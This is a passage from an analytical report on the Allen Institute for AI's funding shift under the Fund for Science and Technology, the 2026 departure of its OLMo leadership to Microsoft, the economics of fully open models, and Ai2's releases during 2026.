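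FFST's largest recent AI project is consistent with the account that it prefers AI as a tool for a scientific problem. In September 2026 it backed AI BioDesign, in which AI models propose new biological molecules, laboratories build and test them, and the results go back into the models. Of the nearly $95 million in funding, the Allen Institute receives $46.1 million, the University of Washington $43.8 million and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center $4.7 million, according to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology*. The project will run for at least five years, so it costs no more than $19 million a year on average. Ai2 is not among the recipients, but this may only reflect the project's basis in protein design, the field in which the University of Washington's David Baker won a Nobel Prize.

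It is hard to know how long the preference will last. FFST's first chief executive, the physician-scientist Lynda Stuart, left on May 8, 2026. FFST gave no reason, and two other executives took over while the board prepared to seek a successor. A new chief executive might value foundation models more or cut Ai2's support further.

### General support and proposals

Ai2's leaders can divide general support among their teams. When they submit proposals for project funding, they still choose what to ask for, but they have good reason to ask for what they think the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST) wants. FFST also normally decides what outside applicants can propose. According to its *Contact Us* page, it doesn't accept unsolicited proposals and posts calls for proposals "when appropriate". Ai2 may well have a more direct way to apply.

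There is a reasonable case for FFST's approach. General support can keep a weak programme going for years because nobody outside has to approve it. FFST also funds cancer research and climate science, and it needs to know a language model's cost and purpose to compare it with that work. A project grant that ran for several years might also give Ai2 more security than a yearly budget.

Foundation models fit this process badly, though. Much of their value comes from uses their builders did not foresee, which are hard to list in an application. Most of the computing can go to exploratory experiments with no guaranteed results. Ai2 also needs to keep the same engineers from one generation of models to the next. If each generation depends on a new grant, some will take other jobs while waiting for a decision.

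Biologists have the same problem with shared collections, and one of FFST's first grants is encouraging for Ai2. It went to a store of more than 350,000 biological samples at Seattle's Benaroya Research Institute. Jane Buckner, the institute's president, told Bishop that many projects depend on this kind of infrastructure but that traditional project grants rarely suit it. Stuart also told the Seattle Times that FFST was "fine with risk", Halverson reported in *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants*. Ai2 could make a similar argument for OLMo, which many researchers share. FFST could still fund a new foundation model through a proposal process if it wanted one.

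### The departures

Ai2 announced on March 12, 2026 that Ali Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was also leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the move for about six months, so the talks began around September 2025, just after FFST's launch. He also said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded and that Ai2 would continue to work on OLMo.

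Later in March, GeekWire reported that Farhadi and Lebrecht were joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led OLMo and was one of the leaders of OMAI. Krishna had led Molmo, Ai2's family of models that handle images as well as text.

By May at least 10 former Ai2 staff were at Microsoft, including what GeekWire called the core of the OLMo effort. The six additional names included Kyle Lo, Luca Soldaini and Dirk Groeneveld, the first author of the original OLMo paper. Ai2 described this as "a small number of departures", which is fair as a share of its roughly 200 employees but understates the loss of experience in training large models.

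In a Q&A that Ai2 posted on May 4, interim chief executive Peter Clark said Ai2 would keep working on open models and long-term research alongside applied AI. This commitment to all three leaves open how Ai2 would choose between them if money ran short. Clark still seems to be in charge. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, a profile written in August 2026 or later, calls him interim chief executive, and Ai2 does not appear to have named a permanent one.

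### Why they left

Hilf gave cost as the reason. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," he told GeekWire in March. For-profit companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing, and the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money. Farhadi wanted to work at that scale, and by Hilf's account he had to go elsewhere to do it.

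This is a convincing reason not to attempt such a programme, since Ai2's whole budget would cover only a small part of it. But it does not explain why Ai2 would stop building models of the size it had already managed. By the estimates in the previous section, computing for the whole Olmo 3 effort may have cost about $15 million, around a tenth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. A defender of Hilf could reply that as the leading models improve, researchers learn less about them by studying a much weaker one, so Ai2 would have to spend more on each generation to keep its models equally useful.

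The unnamed sources put more weight on FFST, telling GeekWire that the change in funding had played a role in the exits. This is plausible, since people who build foundation models might leave if they expected support for that work to shrink. FFST's published description of AI as a tool for health and the environment is also consistent with their account. However, GeekWire did not report whether the sources had left Ai2 themselves, which could incline them to blame its funder. The interest in applications also did not begin with FFST. According to GeekWire's *What's next for the Allen Institute for AI*, Farhadi was already planning for "broader impact" in 2025, when the estate was still paying.

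Hajishirzi's departure is hard to explain by FFST alone. She left OMAI even though its agreement for open models runs until 2030. The agreement pays mainly for computing, so it would not have supported her whole team, but she had enough funded work.

Microsoft offered the researchers far more computing power, and Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna expected to keep their professorships at the University of Washington. Their pay at Microsoft is not public, but Ai2 already paid well for a charity. Hajishirzi earned $633,225 there in 2023, according to ProPublica. Microsoft had also hired researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which depended on FFST. It would therefore probably have approached Ai2's staff whatever their funder did.

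The evidence is not enough to determine exactly how much each cause contributed. Most likely, Microsoft's offer would have tempted some of the team in any year, and the funding change gave them less reason to turn it down. Once Farhadi and Hajishirzi had accepted, their colleagues could also follow people they knew.

### Does full openness depend on nonprofit money?

Ai2's supporters could argue that only an institute like Ai2 can afford to give everything away. This argument assumes that Ai2 has no model sales to protect, that its donors accept public releases as what their money buys, and that its budget is large enough to train models worth releasing.

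Ai2 has almost no sales, so it loses very little when a competitor copies its methods. But a developer with nothing to sell may still keep a model from being fully open by holding back data for copyright or privacy reasons. In October 2026 Ai2 released AstaBrief, a model that writes scientific reports with citations, and called it "open-weights", not fully open.

A developer doesn't have to be a nonprofit to publish its training data and code. Most companies that publish weights, such as Meta with Llama 3.1, keep the training data private, but Nvidia and Hugging Face are exceptions. Nvidia publishes training code and recipes for its Nemotron 3 models, together with the data it has the right to redistribute. Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, released its small SmolLM3 model with its data mixture and training code. Nvidia makes its money from chips and Hugging Face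 from services to people who use models, so neither needs to sell the models themselves. That matters more than whether the developer is a nonprofit. Still, a nonprofit's charitable purpose gives it a lasting reason to publish, whereas a company can change its strategy when openness stops helping its main business.

Governments can also fund open models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. They published the weights, training code and intermediate versions, along with the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3 model. The developers trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, so they did not need a private donor to pay for computing.

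Ai2's donors seem to accept publicly released work as the product of their funding. Both OMAI and Google's climate grant include open releases. FFST does not appear to object to openness either. According to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator*, the partners in AI BioDesign will build open models, datasets and tools. The risk for OLMo is therefore that FFST will fund other kinds of open models instead.

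Applied projects need a foundation model to start from. CellOLMo, for example, a collaboration with the Allen Institute, will combine a language model such as OLMo with data from individual brain cells to study Alzheimer's disease. According to Ai2's job advert for the project, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, the resulting models and code will be released openly. If Ai2 stopped updating OLMo, projects like this could start from another developer's open-weight model. Ai2 could still publish everything it added, but outsiders might not be able to inspect the data used to train the original model.

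Whether the models Ai2 can afford to build are worth releasing depends on what people want them for. According to GeekWire, when Ai2 launched Olmo 3 in November 2025, it said the model outperformed Llama 3.1 and Marin, a fully open model from Stanford. Llama 3.1 was 16 months old by then, so anyone who just wanted the most capable free model had better choices. Capability matters less for research. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its releases to study unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. Some of that work requires the training data, so a stronger model without it would be of little use.

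### What Ai2 has released since March 2026

Ai2 has kept publishing. The table lists its main language-model releases of 2026, with Olmo 3 for comparison, and the software Ai2 uses to train such models.

| Date | Release | Size in parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Up to 32 billion | General use and research |
| March 5, 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | Testing a more efficient design |
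| October 2026 | Olmo-core 3 | Software, not a model | Training large models |
| October 2026 | AstaBrief | 8 billion | Scientific reports with citations |
| Nov 30, 2026 | Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Studying how models learn |
| Dec 1, 2026 | DR Tulu 2 | 4 billion | Researching questions on the web |

Ai2 has also released models for robotics, satellite images and web browsing. Around the start of December, it made four releases in a week, beginning with Olmicro and DR Tulu 2. The other two appear to be MolmoWeb2 and Molmo3, both in the list of collections beside Ai2's *Molmo3* on Hugging Face.

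Olmo Hybrid, the newest general-purpose Olmo, came out a week before Ai2 announced Farhadi's exit, so Olmicro is better evidence of what the remaining staff can do. It consists of five models with a shared design and training recipe, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a way to study language models "on modest compute". Ai2 saved versions of each model throughout training, so researchers can see when an ability appears or restart from an earlier point with different data. Ai2 kept the models small because the people who use them will want to repeat the training many times. It sees them as a modern successor to Pythia, a widely used research suite from 2023.

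DR Tulu 2 answers questions by repeatedly searching and reading. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* explains that the team avoided paying to search the live web during training by collecting web pages in advance and having the model search those. In their experiments, this cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. Across ten benchmarks, the model beat the strongest open rival by an average of 9.7 points. Despite its smaller size, it also beat an agent based on a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model by more than 8 points.

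A project like this would also suit a proposal-based funder, because it has a clear goal and a measurable result. But it is little evidence that Ai2 can still build foundation models. The main Olmo models come in other sizes, so the team probably started from another developer's model and trained it further.

The clearest gap is in larger models. Ai2 has not released a general-purpose Olmo with more than 7 billion parameters since December 2025. The loss of the core of the team may be the reason, but the wait is not yet unusual, since a year also passed between the first OLMo 2 models and Olmo 3. Ai2 appears to intend to build large models again. It redesigned Olmo-core 3 for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, and it has the new OMAI cluster to train them on.

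Ai2 already had the money for its 2026 programmes, so that year's releases cannot show much about the effect of the funding change. Any effect on OLMo would probably appear from 2027, when Ai2 may have to win FFST's approval for the staff and experiments needed for the next large model.
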